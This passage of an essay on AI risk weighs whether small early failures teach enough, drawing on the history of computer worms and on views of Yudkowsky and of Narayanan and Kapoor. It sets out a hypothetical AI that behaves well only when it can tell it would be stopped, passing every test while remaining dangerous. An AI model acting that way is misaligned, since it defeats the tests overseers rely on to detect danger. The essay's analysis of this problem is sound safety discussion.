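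Nearly everyone involved accepts that early failures teach something, and several commenters conclude that the real disagreement is over whether they teach enough. One commenter complains that Yudkowsky's essay can't settle this, because its analogies show only that a problem can be very hard despite earlier experience. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to the worm record, which shows that defenders can learn from earlier failures but not how much people would learn from weak AI systems about much stronger ones.

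Another commenter compares the problem to steering, where a system fails if it drifts off course faster than its controller can correct it. The worm model above works the same way, since the exponent depends on how quickly defenders respond compared with how quickly infections grow. People can measure both speeds for worms, but nobody has measurements of either for a superhuman AI.

An AI might also behave well because it can tell that it is too weak to succeed at causing harm. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system would cause serious harm if it expected to get away with it, and that it can always tell when it would be stopped. It would then pass every test whether or not it was dangerous, so after a thousand good results, the chance that it was dangerous would still be 10 percent. Real systems are unlikely to be so consistent, and OpenAI's models have misbehaved in plain view.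 But if systems became better at judging when they could succeed, a fall in the number of small failures could be a bad sign.

Some malware already tries to detect when someone is testing it, as WannaCry probably did with its kill switch. But defenders could take a worm's code apart, as Spafford did with the Morris worm, and work out what it would do on machines it had not yet reached. This was more reliable than watching how the worm behaved.

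Nobody can yet read an AI model that thoroughly. Narayanan and Kapoor count the ability to look inside a system as an advantage for defenders, but say its value depends on how people design the system and how much they invest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Yudkowsky thinks researchers understand these models far less well than NASA understood space. Better interpretability would let researchers find a dangerous tendency before it caused a failure, so they would depend less on early failures being small.
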